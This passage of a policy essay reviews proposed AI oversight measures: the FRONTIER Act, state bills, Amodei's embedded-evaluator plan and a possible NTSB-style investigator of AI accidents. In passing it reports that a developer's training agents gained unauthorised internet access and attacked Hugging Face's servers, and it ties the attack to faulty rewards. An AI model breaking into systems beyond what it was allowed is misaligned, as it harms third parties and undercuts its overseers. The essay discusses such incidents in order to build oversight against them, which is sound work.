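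The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no further action as of June 2026. Like every other pending federal bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Auditors with access to the records

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. They had developed the bill as part of their draft Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026).

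Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would license independent auditors, and every "very large" developer would have to hire one. The bill tracker PolicyRisk puts the thresholds for that category at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), auditors could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, which is the minimum penalty under the Senate bill.

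The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a stronger right of access than they will have in Illinois, where they can see only what is reasonably necessary for the audit. But its auditors would assess how well a developer manages catastrophic risk rather than explain a past failure. The government would receive the auditor's warning but might not see the reward records behind it.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found a similar weakness in the earlier draft. The draft would have penalised a developer for denying an auditor timely access to records, but did not clearly require the developer to act on the auditor's findings. Bullock still considered it the best federal framework proposed so far, partly because it let the Commerce Department write detailed rules for audits. Those rules could perhaps have specified access to checkpoints and training environments.

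Bullock nevertheless opposed passing the draft as written, because it would have overridden too many state laws. The draft barred states from specifically regulating "development", which it defined to include setting training objectives and training a model. A state law requiring developers to keep their checkpoints would probably have counted as regulating development.

Some in the industry objected to the audits themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) was concerned that an understaffed CAISI would have little influence under another framework, which would have it test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests ran past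 a deadline.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. According to Mission Local, Representative Ro Khanna wants to go further by creating a federal institute that would regulate reinforcement learning itself.

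### Proposals in the states

The Massachusetts Senate voted on 24 July to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The provision is part of an economic development bill, but the House version omits it. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers were still working on the bill on 3 December. They have until 5 January to agree. An evaluator could run most such tests on a working copy of the model, without its training records.

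OpenAI's leaders opposed California's SB 1047, but since the intrusion they have called for SB 53 to be strengthened, Mission Local reports. Governor Newsom's office responded to criticism by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will also affect other governments.

The simplest improvement would be to make developers report any break-in by their models, even if nobody is hurt. That would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. To help investigators find the cause, the legislature would also have to require developers to keep the relevant training records and show them to the state.

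### Amodei's evaluators inside the laboratory

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a federal law based on five principles. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and control over the industry's pace. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the proposal. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. The government could block a release, and could block training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

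Embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. The EU's implementing regulation uses a similar standard for access to models. At OpenAI, such an evaluator might have seen agents getting unauthorised internet access in May, two months before the public heard of the intrusion. But a law would need to specify which employee's access an evaluator gets, because a security guard at a large developer doesn't see the same files as the head of reinforcement learning.

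Amodei also wants developers to share key sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". A law that required sharing only with evaluators could leave the government without any right to see the training records.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of these rules, while businesses with many small custom models cannot.

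His objection would be persuasive against a law that applied to everyone, but less so against one limited to the largest developers. Anthropic proposed a limited framework of this kind in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

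Sacks has a better point about companies that customise very large open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act (U.S. Congress, 2026) counts both the original training and later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. A small firm that slightly modified such a model might therefore be working with a "frontier model", though it would be far too small to need an auditor.

Others distrust the plan because of who proposed it. After Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The November plan partly addresses this concern by giving the government power to stop Anthropic too.

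Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

### Britain's choice between a bill and international principles

A British parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that countries should agree on international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

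International agreement would help with developers whose models and staff are abroad. But a declaration of principles can't compel a company to hand over a checkpoint, so Parliament would still have to legislate. Without waiting for other countries, it could give the AI Security Institute powers like Ofcom's to demand information and watch tests.

### An accident investigator for AI

Auditors and evaluators mostly try to prevent failures. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains transport failures after they happen, and a similar body could investigate AI failures.

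The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Its investigators can inspect records and facilities related to an accident. When they test part of an aircraft, the NTSB alone decides how to run the test, who runs it and who may watch. After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records until the NTSB takes or releases them.

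The NTSB uses what it calls the party system, inviting the airline, the manufacturers and sometimes the pilots' union to lend it technical experts, because Boeing's engineers know Boeing's aircraft best. These parties help gather the facts but may not send lawyers or insurers. The agency then writes its own analysis and decides on the probable cause.

Section 1154 of Title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages. This keeps the agency from becoming a witness for one side. But people who sue can still obtain the company's own records and use factual reports by individual investigators.

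Suppose a similar board for AI had existed in July 2026. Once OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it would have had to notify the board and stop deleting related checkpoints, reward records and logs. Both companies would have become parties to the investigation. OpenAI's engineers could have shown investigators how to run the training environments, and Hugging Face's engineers could have checked OpenAI's timeline against their own server records. Investigators could then have compared checkpoints from before and after the May incidents on tasks they chose themselves.

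The party system would work less well for AI than for aircraft. An airline and an engine maker often have reasons to blame each other, so each checks the other's account. An AI developer may have built the model, the training environment and the test, in which case no other party could challenge its explanation of the rewards. The board would therefore need its own experts or experts from groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

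Even in aviation, a party to an investigation can misuse its position. In 2024 the NTSB restricted Boeing's access to information about an investigation after the company discussed unpublished details with reporters. The NTSB was investigating how a panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines plane that January. Boeing could not find records of who had removed and refitted the panel at its factory months earlier, and security footage that might have shown the work had been overwritten.

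An AI investigator would be unable to examine checkpoints deleted before an accident. Aviation rules partly solve this problem by requiring airliners to carry flight recorders on every flight. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to save checkpoints and reward records during every large training run.

Congress would also have to decide which failures count as accidents. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the government still has no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law requiring such reports. A definition for AI might not cover the July intrusion unless it included some failures of unreleased models.

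Protection from lawsuits might persuade developers to be more candid, but a rule copied from the NTSB's would cover only suits for damages. California is seeking civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's operations, so such a rule might not stop the state from using the report. Extending the protection to cases like California's would make engineers more willing to explain a bad reward but would also make it harder for a state to hold their employer responsible.

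The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration can turn those on aviation into binding rules, but no federal agency has comparable authority over AI training.

| Proposal | Does it name training evidence? | Would developers have to preserve it? | Does it cover unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, including weights, training data and code | No | Yes, if they are for use in commerce |
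| FRONTIER Act | Auditors see "materials, records, and assessments" | No duty apparent | At least partly; the sponsors' summary mentions internal use |
| Amodei's plan | Not specifically; evaluators get access similar to employees' | Not mentioned | Yes, from the start of training |
| Investigator modelled on the NTSB | Congress could list it | Yes, after an accident | Only if the definition of an accident includes them |

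### Who should hold the weights?

A government copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. Stanton reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security around its weights. If a leading developer needs more time to protect its own weights, lawmakers should not assume that an agency could protect several companies' weights at once. The Energy Department has long experience guarding nuclear secrets, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no security standard for the weights the department would receive.

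The government might also use the weights for purposes other than testing. The bill doesn't forbid the department to share them with the Pentagon, which threatened Anthropic in February to get wider use of its models. Developers have other reasons to worry about sudden government action. According to Bullock, officials used export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw public access. He argues that the government needs proper legislation because the company had no due process.

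Slobogin's objection to relaxed subpoena rules for personal records would also apply to training data, which can include people's conversations with chatbots. The bill sets no limit on how officials could search or reuse that material.

Inspecting the model on the developer's premises, as in the refunds example, would avoid most of these dangers. The bill requires developers to "provide" materials to the Energy Secretary, which seems to mean handing over copies, so Congress should state that on-site access is enough. Congress could also require officials who want a copy to convince a judge that they need one.

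Classified tests are an exception, because the department could not safely type secret questions about nuclear weapons into a company's ordinary computers. In 2024 its nuclear security agency tested one of Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment, with the company's cooperation. Investigators rarely need secret questions to find out why a model misbehaved, so they could do most of that work at the developer's offices.
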